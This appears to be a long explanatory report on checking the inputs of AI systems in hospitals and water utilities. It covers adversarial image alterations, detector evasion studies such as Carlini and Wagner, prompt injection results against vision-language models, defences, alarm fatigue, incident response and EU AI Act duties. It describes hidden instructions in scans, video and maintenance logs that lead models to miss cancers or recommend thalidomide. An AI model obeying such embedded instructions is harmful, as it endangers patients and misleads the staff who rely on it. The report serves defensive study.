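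Planned work can trigger alarms that correctly flag an abnormal reading but have a harmless cause. For example, when a technician disconnects a level sensor for calibration, the control room may see a flat reading. The company can link the detector to its work orders and suspend only the checks that use that sensor. Switching off the whole detector would leave the rest of the plant unmonitored during the work.

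Detection rates are hard to estimate precisely because few attacks have been recorded. If a detector finds 12 of the 15 attacks in WADI, its true detection rate on similar attacks could be from about 52% to 96%. Most water companies have no recorded attacks of their own to add.

A company can test a detector on a copy of its own records. Staff might freeze a level reading in the copy, or make it drift slowly, at a hundred different times of the year and count how often the detector responds within an hour. Running the detector on the unaltered records would show how many alarms it raises on ordinary days, during storms and during maintenance. An active check, which adds a signal to the process and looks for the response, needs a separate test on the live plant because the old records contain no such response.

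## Inputs crafted to look normal: adversarial examples and hidden instructions

Testing a detector on old records with one reading frozen shows how it handles faults and crude attacks, but not how it handles an attacker who has studied it. A check for unusual inputs can catch bad inputs only if they look different from good ones. Faults often do, because nobody designed them to look normal. An informed attacker, however, looks for an input that misleads the model and passes the check.

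### What an attacker needs

The argument that detectors are weak against such attackers has three premises:

1. The attacker can supply data to the model or alter data on the way to it.
2. The attacker knows the model and the detector well enough to predict their responses, or can try inputs on a copy.
3. The attacker can change the input in enough ways to mislead the model and keep the detector's score below its threshold.

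If all three hold, the attacker can search for a suitable input before sending anything, though one may not exist.

Attackers can often reach a model's inputs more easily in a hospital than in a plant. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, point out that outside radiologists may supply images on unprotected discs. The person who submits the data can also be the attacker. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, describe how a doctor might alter skin photographs to justify payment for unnecessary surgery, or an insurer might alter eye images to avoid paying for treatment. At the water company, an outsider would have to break in to change a tank reading. Maintenance logs are more exposed because contractors write some of the entries.

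Attackers can also learn about medical image models more easily than about the water company's learned models. Finlayson and colleagues note that most successful medical image models are adapted from a few publicly available networks. A commercial product may also be the same in every hospital that buys it, so an attacker could study a copy elsewhere. The water company's learned models depend on its own records, which an outsider would have to steal, but anyone can work out the equation used in its water-balance check.

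The two settings differ most in how freely an attacker can alter the input. A 512 by 512 pixel CT slice contains 262,144 values, and an attacker can change each one slightly without breaking a physical law. At the tank, a false level reading has to agree with two flow readings and still be wrong by enough to cause an overflow. The argument therefore applies much better to images and free text than to a few readings linked by physics.

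### Changes too small for a doctor to notice

Finlayson and colleagues built three medical image models and altered the test images in ways that people could not see. The attacker had the model itself in one test and only a separately trained model of the same design in another. The table shows the share of images that each model classified correctly.

| Images and condition | Unaltered | Attacker had a similar model | Attacker had the model |
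|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs, diabetic damage | 91.0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 94.9% | 15.1% | 0% |
| Skin photographs, melanoma | 87.6% | 37.9% | 0% |

When the attacker had the model, its average confidence in its wrong answers was 100%, higher than its confidence on unaltered images. A check that flags low confidence would have passed these images.

The team also placed visible patches in the images. Patches made with access to the model reduced its accuracy to below 1%, while patches cut from ordinary medical images left it between 67.5% and 92.1%. If someone put a patch in front of the lens, the camera would sign an image that already contained it, so the signature would be valid.

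Some of the researchers took the warning to a wider audience in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019). The Berkman Klein Center (2019), where two of the co-authors worked, acknowledged that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact outside research.

Medical models remain vulnerable in newer experiments. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used an image-generating model to make plausible changes to X-rays instead of adding noise. The classifiers' AUC fell to 0.39–0.56 for one lung condition and 0.44–0.49 for a set of diseases, about as good as guessing or worse. Clinicians' interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in the first test but only 73.8% in the second. About a quarter of the images in the second test may therefore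 have changed in medically important ways, which would make them closer to forgeries than to adversarial examples.

### Detectors and attackers who adapt

The standard evidence against detectors is still Carlini and Wagner (2017), *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, which tested ten detection methods on small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The paper considered attackers who did not know about the detector, those who knew its type but had no copy, and those who knew everything about it. The fully informed attackers evaded all ten methods.

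Some detectors failed even against attackers who weren't trying to evade them. One detector, similar to the nearest-neighbour method described earlier, compared an image's features with those of the training images. It rated 80% of the altered photographs of objects as more normal than the originals.

The most effective method ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged an image if the answers varied. It caught 95% of the altered object photographs when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who knew about it could still evade it, but only with changes about five times as large, which people could not see in the object photographs.

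Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a mathematical reason to doubt claims of success. Suppose a detector either rejects or correctly labels every altered image within a distance ε of the original, and accepts and correctly labels the original itself. It can then be turned into a classifier that resists all changes up to ε/2:

1. Take an altered image within ε/2 of the original. If the detector accepts it, use the detector's label, which must be correct.
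2. If the detector rejects it, search all images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original is among them.
3. Use the label of the image found. It is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label must also be correct.

The search would take far too long in practice, so the proof doesn't provide a usable classifier or rule out a good detector. It can still be used to check whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifiers resisted changes of up to 4 steps on a 255-step brightness scale for about 79% of images in a standard collection. A detector said to handle 90% of images under changes of up to 8 steps would imply a classifier that handles 90% under changes of up to 4 steps, well beyond any known at the time. The claimed results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a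 similar breakthrough, which their developers had not claimed.

The result applies to attackers who can choose the worst possible change within the limit. A detector could still catch most people who use a standard attack without testing it against that detector.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a detector for medical images that adds faint random noise to an image and flags it if the model's output changes sharply. Noise tends to disrupt a carefully calculated alteration more than the picture itself. Across three kinds of medical image, three networks and four standard attacks, the method caught 94.8% of altered images on average, with a false alarm rate of 3.0%. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for one attack on eye photographs.

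These attacks targeted the classifiers, so the results are good evidence only about attackers who ignore the detector. The evidence is weak for attackers who know about it, because Carlini and Wagner evaded a detector that, like this one, relied on randomness. At the example hospital, the new method would raise about six false alarms a day.

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) examined how detectable adversarial alterations to medical images are. According to *LatAtk*, that study found that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs, but that the alterations are highly detectable because many lie outside the diseased area. *LatAtk* presents an attack that addresses this weakness by concentrating on the diseased area.

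### Data and instructions in one channel

A database can store "delete all records" in a notes field without acting on it, because the program keeps commands separate from data. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and a referral letter as one sequence of text, all of which affects its answer. Training makes the model more likely to follow the developer than the letter, but nothing in the sequence enforces that priority. A model can therefore treat input data as instructions, as *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* explains.

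A hidden instruction can be in any content the model receives, including small or faint text in an image. At the water company, a contractor's log entry might include an instruction to report a pump as inspected. A statistical check is unlikely to flag the entry, because its length, vocabulary and format can all be normal.

Clusmann and colleagues tested this with images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer, including CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, tissue samples and photographs. They made 594 attacks on four general-purpose models: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. Without an attack, the models missed 17% to 41% of the cancers. With an instruction to ignore the cancer, they missed 57% to 92%. The researchers used the difference as the attack success rate, which was 33% for Claude 3 Opus, 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51% for Reka Core and 67% for GPT-4o. The high miss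 rates without an attack suggest that none of these models was ready for diagnosis.

Lee and colleagues' tests of medical advice, described earlier, used small, inexpensive models and 12 situations, such as a patient with a headache or nausea in pregnancy. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite each gave the attacker's unsafe recommendation in all 36 attacks, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36. In 69% of the attacked conversations, the recommendation was still present two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

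Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested models on 100 short clips of operations and bowel examinations. The models answered questions such as whether there was bleeding or whether a needle remained in the patient. The researchers added a false statement to either the question or the picture. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

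| Model | No attack | False text in the question | False text on screen throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Many of these statements were closer to false data than to hidden commands. For example, the picture might carry a label stating that an automatic system had detected no bleeding. A model that never followed commands in an image could still rely on that label. Lee and colleagues similarly used invented research summaries to support dangerous drugs.

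### Whether newer models do better

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison because they tested an older and a newer Gemini model on the same video clips. When false text stayed on screen throughout, accuracy fell by 52 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and by 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model sometimes warned that the label did not match the video. Despite this improvement, it was right half the time under attack, so it is still unsafe to rely on.

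Lee and colleagues found less sign of progress when they tested three leading models in October 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in all five attacks, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None of the models recommended it without an attack. The much smaller Claude 3 Haiku had refused thalidomide all three times in the main experiment, but the researchers refined the attack before testing Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the comparison is unfair to the newer model.

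Five attempts in one situation are too few to rank these models or estimate a general success rate, but they show that a newer, larger model is not a sufficient defence. Developers have since released more models, so an operator needs tests of the version it runs.

### What the defences achieve

Adversarial training adds altered images with the correct labels to a model's training data. It has the best experimental support of the defences for images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), ordinary models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0% under a strong attack, while adversarially trained models kept between 57% and 74% on five datasets. The adversarially trained models scored between 73% and 84% on unaltered images, so the attack still lowered their balanced accuracy by 6 to 19 points.

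The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training makes models less accurate. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, concludes that it rarely restores the original performance and often lowers accuracy overall. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports better resistance with no loss of performance, but the task was finding faint objects in a test device, which is simpler than diagnosing patients. Hospitals process far more ordinary scans than manipulated ones, so even a small loss of accuracy could harm more patients than the training protects.

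Input filtering is meant to remove or reject the harmful part of an input. Carlini and Wagner found that slightly blurring an image undid 80% of the simpler alterations, but gave no protection against an attacker who expected it. For video, Zhang and colleagues suggest checking frames for embedded text before the model receives them. This would catch a crude label, but operating-room video may already show equipment readings, which false text can imitate. When the researchers tried this, GPT-o4-mini-high recognised bleeding in 50% of clips, compared with 80% without an attack. A filter that removed all text would also remove genuine readings.

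Marking untrusted text means placing a document between labels and telling the model to treat everything inside as data. Because the labels are part of the same text, the model is less likely to follow a hidden instruction but still can. Labels also don't help when the document contains a false statement instead of a command, or when malicious software in the browser alters the user's question, as in the October 2025 test by Lee and colleagues.

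Clusmann and colleagues propose enforcing the structure of the prompt in this way but did not test it. They did test a related measure, adding an instruction to behave ethically, which cut the share of successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not significantly help the other three models. Having a second copy of the model check the first answer and look for malicious content was also ineffective for those three. The second copy received the same image and had the same weaknesses.

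Limiting what the system may do works even if the model follows the hidden instruction. A program that summarises a referral needs access to only one patient's record, so it should not be able to list every patient with HIV or send e-mail. The water company can let a model draft a work order from the maintenance log but give it no connection to the pumps. The argument for these limits rests on logic rather than experiments, because a model cannot misuse a permission that the surrounding software never grants. These limits don't prevent a false summary, which may be all an attacker wants.

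Independent confirmation addresses that gap if the evidence comes from somewhere the attacker could not reach. An engineer can inspect the pump that the log describes as inspected. A doctor can read the original referral or interpret the scan without first seeing the model's answer. Pal and colleagues' results support this for adversarial examples, since clinicians usually interpreted the altered X-rays as before. The forged tumours described earlier show the limits of this approach, because the radiologists were looking at false images.

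Zhang and colleagues argue that watching the same screen as the model is not a sufficient safeguard, because false text can look like part of the equipment's normal display. A surgeon may still see bleeding directly, but that check depends on the surgeon not waiting for the model to report it.

### Are detectors worth having?

Critics argue that detectors give false assurance. An attacker who can test inputs on a copy of the detector will send only those that pass, so the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the inputs are genuine. The harm is greatest if a hospital replaces a safeguard that works, such as a radiologist's independent reading, with the detector.

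The case for detectors is that many attackers are careless or poorly informed. Carlini and Wagner's own experiments partly support that case. Some detectors caught nearly all attacks by people who did not know about the detector, and one forced informed attackers to make much larger changes to the input. Lee et al. and Zhang et al. recommend input checks as one of several layers of defense.

The two sides largely have different attackers in mind. The critics are right about an attacker who has a copy of the product, time to experiment and a valuable target. A company seeking to influence the result of a drug trial is one example. Their argument is also strong where the detector's design is public. The defenders have a better case when the attacker is an opportunist who uses a ready-made attack, or who puts the same hidden sentence in documents sent to many organisations without knowing what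 checks each one uses.

A detector's protection also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Suppose it has a 95% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. An attacker who can make 20 attempts without consequences has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If the hospital cuts off the sender after the first alarm, that chance falls to 5%. A detector is therefore a stronger deterrent to a clinic that submits images under its own name than to an anonymous outsider who can keep trying.

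Detectors add less at the water company, because a second, protected level sensor works even against an intruder who knows exactly how the company checks its readings. For a model that reads maintenance logs, a filter for suspicious sentences is easy to set up, but strict limits on the model's permissions protect the pumps even if the filter fails.

A hospital considering a detector can ask the vendor how well it performed against attackers who knew its design. Carlini and Wagner recommend that developers run this test with a strong attack and report the share of attacks caught at a 1% false alarm rate.

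## From alarm to action

Suppose a vendor shows that its detector catches 99% of altered scans and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. If someone has tampered with one scan in 10,000, the example hospital, with 200 head scans a day, will receive an altered scan about once every 50 days. In that time, the detector will probably catch the altered scan, but it will also flag about 100 ordinary ones, or two a day. Only about one alarm in 100 will be real, and staff may dismiss alarms for seven weeks before a real one.

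Nobody knows how often people tamper with scans. If the rate were one in a million, the hospital would get one altered scan and about 10,000 false alarms in nearly 14 years. Faulty scans are more common. If the detector also responds to faults and one scan a day is faulty, about one alarm in three will point to a real fault. Radiographers can correct faulty scans, so it makes sense to send them the alarms and teach them when to call the security team.

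A second check can remove most false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first, works independently of it and examines only the flagged scans, the number of false alarms over 50 days will fall from 100 to about one. About half of the remaining alarms will be real, and the two checks together will still catch 98% of altered scans.

This improvement depends on the two checks raising false alarms independently of each other. Suppose both react to metal implants, so the second check also flags half of the ordinary scans flagged by the first. The hospital then gets 50 false alarms in 50 days, and only about one alarm in 50 is real. A second image-analysis program may well share the first one's weaknesses, whereas comparing the file with the copy on the scanner relies on different evidence.

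Checking only the scans most likely to be altered can also make a larger share of alarms real. Suppose four of the 200 daily scans arrive on discs from other clinics and account for half of all tampering. A detector that checks only those four will raise about two false alarms in 50 days, and one alarm in five will be real. The hospital would need another safeguard for the other half of the altered scans.

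### Alarm fatigue

Staff who hear too many alarms may respond slowly or stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Much of the evidence comes from intensive care, where monitors track each patient's heart rate and blood oxygen. Published counts vary widely. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version* cites 100 to 400 alarms per bed per day, while *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 per patient and a maximum of 1,503.

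Estimates of the share of false alarms differ partly because some include true alarms that require no action, such as those caused by a brief drop in oxygen that corrects itself. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* combines these with false alarms, such as those caused by a loose sensor, and cites a range of 85% to 99%. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study that classed 70.8% of alarms as valid and 15.3% as false. An operator should count the two kinds separately, because repairing a sensor fixes the false alarms, while the others require a change of threshold. According to *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, the main cause of false alarms is thresholds that do not suit the patient's condition.

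*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly staff responded to 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. At the urban and academic hospitals, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm after 11 seconds and a low-severity one after 132. The delay grew by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour if the alarm was severe, and for every 4.8 if it was not. If that relation held, doubling the rate from 120 to 240 an hour would add about one second to the response to severe alarms and 25 seconds to the response to the others. Staff evidently respond to severe alarms first and let the others wait, and an alarm about an odd input will usually look like one of the others. However, the study did not randomise alarm rates, and it measured how quickly staff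 confirmed alarms, not whether they dealt with them correctly.

CISA warns that alarm errors from AI can distract control-room staff and cause unnecessary shutdowns, but it gives no figures. Based on the test results described earlier, a detector that scores readings every ten seconds could raise about 190 false flags a day. If the software shows each one separately, staff would see one every seven or eight minutes on average.

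Control rooms also receive alerts from other security products. Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) covers a survey by Palo Alto Networks, which sells such products, of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders. Large operators averaged seven separate security tools, and 59% of respondents said the tools made operations more complicated. Just over half still sorted alerts by hand or by a standard severity score, which doesn't account for local consequences such as whether a particular tank would flood a street.

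### Setting a threshold by the cost of errors

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose checking a flagged scan takes a radiographer ten minutes and costs $20, and each missed altered scan causes $100,000 of harm. The table compares three thresholds for the hospital's 73,000 scans a year.

| Altered scans caught / ordinary scans flagged | False alarms a year | Yearly cost if 1 scan in 10,000 is altered | Yearly cost if 1 in 100,000 is altered |
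|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 0.2% | 146 | $39,000 | $7,000 |
| 99% / 1% | 730 | $22,000 | $15,000 |
| 99.9% / 5% | 3,650 | $74,000 | $73,000 |

The middle setting is cheapest at the higher rate of tampering, and the first setting is cheapest at the lower rate. Since the hospital doesn't know the actual rate, it should compare the settings at several plausible rates before choosing one.

These costs hold only if staff act on every real alarm. If they have grown used to false alarms and dismiss one real alarm in five, the middle setting will miss about 1.5 altered scans a year instead of 0.07. The cost of missed scans will rise from about $7,000 to $152,000, an increase far larger than any difference between the settings in the table. The hospital can measure how often staff dismiss real alarms by occasionally adding a marked test scan to the queue, outside any patient's record, and noting whether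 anyone responds.

Different actions also need different thresholds. An action is worth taking when the chance of a real problem exceeds the cost of the action divided by the loss it would prevent. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, unplanned downtime cost an average of $288,563 an hour. If an hour's shutdown would prevent $10 million of damage from an attack, it is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above 2.9%. An alarm that is right once in 100 times doesn't justify that shutdown, but it easily justifies a $50 visit by an engineer. A plant should use its own downtime costs, because this average comes from a vendor's survey of many kinds of company.

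Staff who are tired of alarms may raise a threshold or switch a detector off. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has a safety goal that calls for policies on alarm settings and on disabling alarms, as *Associations of alarm fatigue* explains. An operator can set a similar policy for input detectors by naming who may change a threshold and recording their reasons.

### What to do when an alarm sounds

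1. **Hold or label the output.** The hospital keeps the result for the flagged scan off the worklist or adds a warning to it. The water company stops the pump model's recommendations from reaching the pumps.
2. **Preserve the input and logs.** Staff copy them to storage that the affected systems can't change, before anyone restarts or cleans a machine.
3. **Compare the input with an independent source.** A radiographer checks the patient's identity and earlier images, or an engineer measures the tank by hand.
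4. **Sort the problem into fault, drift or attack.** The evidence for each is described below.
5. **Tell the people responsible.** They are the clinical or process lead, the security team and the developer, as well as any authority that the law requires the operator to inform.
6. **Repair, retrain or restore.** The operator returns the system to use only after it passes a test on inputs with known correct outputs.

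The order suits a routine alarm. If the tank may be about to overflow, the process lead has to hear first.

In the fourth step, staff can usually trace a fault to one device or connection. Drift continues even though every device passes inspection. Signs of an attack include a failed signature, an unexplained login or a configuration change without a work order. Staff can look for innocent causes first, but they need a time limit. If nobody has explained the tank reading after four hours, for example, the security team should take over.

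Sorting alarms often fails because the evidence is missing. In May 2025, attackers broke into a US utility through software for managing mobile devices and used stolen credentials to move through its network. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) reports that neighbouring networks had too little monitoring data for investigators to confirm whether the attackers had moved towards the control systems. In many OT incidents, "no one knew what they were looking at", according to the SANS Institute, which trains security staff.

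The last step includes reviewing earlier outputs. If a scanner fault began 12 days before the alarm, the model has already processed up to 2,400 faulty scans, and the hospital has to decide which a radiologist should reread. Staff also have to remove the bad inputs from the reference data and from anything the developer will use for retraining. After an attack, the company should restore a backup from before the intrusion, since a later one may contain the intruder's changes. Telling the developer matters even when the fault is local, because other customers may have the same scanner.

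### What to log, and what it costs in privacy

Besides logging inputs and outputs, CISA recommends timestamps and a separate identity for the AI, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of staff. For the steps above, an operator also needs to record the source device, the versions of the model and the reference data, the detector's score, the threshold in use, and what staff did about the alarm. Clocks also have to agree, because if the controller's clock is five minutes slow, a pump may seem to respond before anyone has sent the command.

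*State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, a SANS survey of 330 professionals (Christopher, 2025), found that about half of incidents in industrial control systems were detected within a day, but 17% took more than a month to detect and 9% more than three months. An operator that deletes its logs after 30 days would have lost the logs from the start of at least one in six of these incidents. The law may require operators to keep logs for longer.

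Keeping everything is expensive and intrusive. A head scan of 200 slices takes up about 100 megabytes, so a second copy of every scan would add nearly eight terabytes a year. Each copy also gives more people access to health data, and removing the patient's name doesn't fully protect their privacy because a head scan can show their face. Logs of who dismissed which alarm also record the work of individual employees.

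The hospital can keep less patient data in its logs and save storage space by recording a cryptographic hash of each scan and a pointer to the scan in the archive, and keeping full copies only of flagged scans and a small random sample. It can use the hash to detect that someone altered an archived scan, but not to restore the original. Tank readings contain no patient data and take up little space, so the water company has less reason to delete them.

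### Can people do the work without the model?

Switching off an AI system is safe only if the fallback works. In its 2026 survey, the SANS Institute asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control systems. According to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026), 15% said yes, 34% said partially, and 40% did not know. Every security chief surveyed expected the plant to keep running through a full compromise of the office network, 62% of them by temporary manual control. The practitioners' doubts deserve more weight because they were the larger group and would have to do the manual work.

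An earlier SANS Institute survey, from 2023, seems more encouraging, with 56% of organisations having a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity. The two results don't establish a decline, because a company can rehearse a plan for an afternoon without being able to follow it for two days.

Two days of manual operation is a realistic requirement. In Christopher's 2025 survey, 56% of incidents took at least two days to repair after containment, and about a fifth took more than a month. These shares are approximate because only roughly 70 respondents had had an incident. Not every repair would require manual operation.

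Losing one AI model is much less serious than losing central control. If a water company switches off the AI model that runs its pumps, the controllers can still run them by fixed rules. But those rules use the same tank reading as the model, so switching the model off doesn't help if the level sensor is wrong. The fallback needs a second sensor or a person who measures the tank.

CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the ability to operate equipment safely without it, but gives no measurements. Help Net Security reports a related weakness in the SANS results, where 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay incident response or create severe operational risk.

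Practice is the obvious remedy, but most of the evidence for it is about confidence. SecurityWeek reports that in the 2024 SANS survey, organisations that tested more often were more confident that they could operate manually. The security chiefs in the 2026 survey were also confident, but only 14% of the leaders reported routine technical tests. Plant managers and frontline engineers and operators were required to join only 58% of the leaders' discussion exercises, while office IT security staff were required to join 83%. The water company could instead run without the pump model one day a month. With five shift teams taking turns, each team would practise about every five months.

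### Stop at once, or continue with a warning?

The case for stopping immediately is strongest when the system acts before a person can intervene. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) covers a separate SANS survey, in which 26% of AI systems in operational use could write data or commands back to control systems, and respondents were unsure about another 26%. If a company doesn't know whether its AI can move a valve, it can't rely on an on-screen warning. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey report, recommends checks between the AI and the controller that reject values outside equipment limits, cap the speed of changes, and require a person to approve safety-related ones. With these checks in place, a suspicious input is less likely to require an immediate stop.

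Stopping the model can also be cheap. Suppose running the pumps by fixed rules costs the water company an extra $200 a day in electricity, and a flood would cost $50,000. Stopping the model for a day is worth the money if the chance of a flood is above 0.4%. An alarm that is right once in 100 times is therefore enough to justify stopping, provided that the fixed rules use the water level from a reliable sensor.

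A weakened model may still be better than the fallback. Suppose images from a new scanner reduce the share of bleeds the detector catches from 86% to 70%. With ten bleeds a day, it would still move seven patients up the queue, by about 18 minutes each on the earlier figures. Switching it off would delay those seven without helping the three it misses. Keeping it on, with a warning that an unflagged scan may still show a bleed, is the better choice here because a radiologist reads every scan anyway. The case for switching it off is stronger if the new scanner raises the false alarm rate to 50%. The detector would then flag about 100 scans a day, and moving half of all scans to the front of the queue would help almost nobody.

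If an alarm stops the system automatically, an intruder who can set off the alarm can also switch off the system. Staff stop noticing warnings, so an operator that keeps the system running under a warning should set a date by which someone must either fix the problem or stop the system. A partial stop is often enough. The hospital can exclude one scanner's images, and the water company can keep the model's forecasts on screen but block its pump settings.

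### Who runs and pays for monitoring

The University of Michigan's decision to switch off its sepsis alerts, described earlier, is a documented hospital example. The decision depended on nurses who reported a problem and a committee that could act, not on a statistical detector.

Surveys give a rough picture of security monitoring at plants, but that monitoring may not include checks on AI inputs. In Christopher's survey, 57% of respondents had a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks, either shared between office IT and OT or dedicated to OT. Another 23% monitored centrally without one. Half coordinated separate IT and OT teams. Only 49% had detection designed for OT. Full visibility was less common closer to the equipment, falling from 20% at level 3, where the water company has its historian, to 10% at level 2, where its SCADA system runs.

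Regulation and budgets both affect what operators buy. Christopher reports that 72% of compliance programmes had increased spending on logging, monitoring and detection because of regulation. In the 2026 survey, dedicated OT detection platforms caught 38% of incidents, more than any other method, but 43% of respondents named budget as the main barrier to expanding detection. Claroty's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026) highlights both figures. Claroty sponsored the survey and sells OT security products, so it benefits from highlighting them.

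SecurityWeek notes that the chief information security officer is usually the main owner of OT cybersecurity. If only that officer's budget funds monitoring, nobody may pay to find jammed sensors or drifting inputs, which are maintenance and operations problems. A company can avoid this gap by deciding which department will check each AI system's inputs. The groundwork for that is mapping which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity. Only 11.9% of respondents had formally done this in a survey that Nozomi Networks co-sponsored and described in *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026).

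The main cost may be having someone available at all hours. At ten minutes each, the hospital's 730 false alarms take about 120 hours a year. But one desk staffed around the clock needs more than four full-time employees, before counting holidays and sick leave. A small hospital or water company could give the job of answering alarms to staff already on duty at night, such as a radiographer or control-room operator, and have a specialist on call.

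## Legal duties of operators and developers

Operators can choose which department responds to an alarm, but they must follow the law on who reports a failure and who may repair it. The EU's AI Act contains the most specific rules on input data, but as of December 2026 they do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For now, hospitals and utilities in the EU are subject to older laws on medical devices and cybersecurity, which only partly cover AI inputs.

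In the Act, the developer is the "provider", and "operator" covers developers, importers and distributors as well as the hospital or water company. These terms are taken from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text.

### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

The duties on inputs apply only to high-risk systems. A medical AI product is high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. Most diagnostic software, including a bleeding detector, requires this assessment. Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

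A safety component either serves to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or would endanger them if it failed. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The water company's pump model is meant to save electricity, which favours exclusion, but it probably counts as a safety component if it controls the pumps directly and an error could flood a street. If the controller's fixed rules stop the pumps at a safe level whatever the model recommends, the company has a good argument that a failure of the model would endanger nobody. A recital in the original Act also excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity, so a detector that only looks for intruders altering sensor readings would not itself be high-risk.

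| System | Input-data duties apply from |
|---|---|
| New safety component in water, gas, heating or electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| New emergency triage system | 2 December 2027 |
| New medical device that needs independent assessment, such as a bleeding detector | 2 August 2028 |
| Any of these already on the market before its date, with an unchanged design | No date; 2 August 2030 if intended for public authorities |
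| Pump model whose failure endangers nobody | Never |

Some triage systems are also medical devices. The Omnibus has their developers follow the assessment procedure in medical device law but does not specify which of the two dates applies. A hospital that buys such a system would be safer planning for 2027.

The exemption for older products also covers new units of the same type and model, provided the developer lawfully sold at least one unit before the deadline. If a product was first sold in 2027, a private hospital that buys it in 2029 would therefore have no duties under Article 26 for it. A state-run hospital may count as a public authority, in which case it would have to comply by August 2030. A significant design change ends the exemption, which gives developers some reason to delay a redesign that would make the model work better with newer scanners.

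The Act's treatment of medical devices may still change. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act does not apply directly, but left medical devices in Section A. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a separate plan to simplify device law, would move medical devices to Section B too, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). If Parliament and the Council adopted it in that form, Articles 15 and 26 would no longer apply directly to a bleeding detector.

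The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where device law already gives equal protection, so that some duties under the Act can be reduced. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 but not Article 26, so a hospital would keep its Article 26 duties even if the developer's duties were reduced.

### What Article 26 requires of operators

The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires an operator to ensure that input data are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, to the extent that it controls them. The example hospital controls which scanner and slice thickness it uses, but not which diseases its patients have. The water company owns the sensor, the controller and the historian, so it controls almost everything about a tank reading until the reading enters an outside cloud service.

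Article 26 requires input data to be relevant and representative but does not mention accuracy. For training data, Article 10 also requires developers to use data that are, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A reading from a jammed level sensor is still relevant, and one day of false readings hardly makes a year of data unrepresentative, so a company could argue that it had met its Article 26 duty while feeding its model false data.

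That argument fails if the developer's instructions call for calibrated sensors, because Article 26 also requires operators to follow the instructions. Detailed instructions may therefore do more to ensure sound input data than the duty on input data does. If the instructions are vague, the operator has few obligations it could clearly breach.

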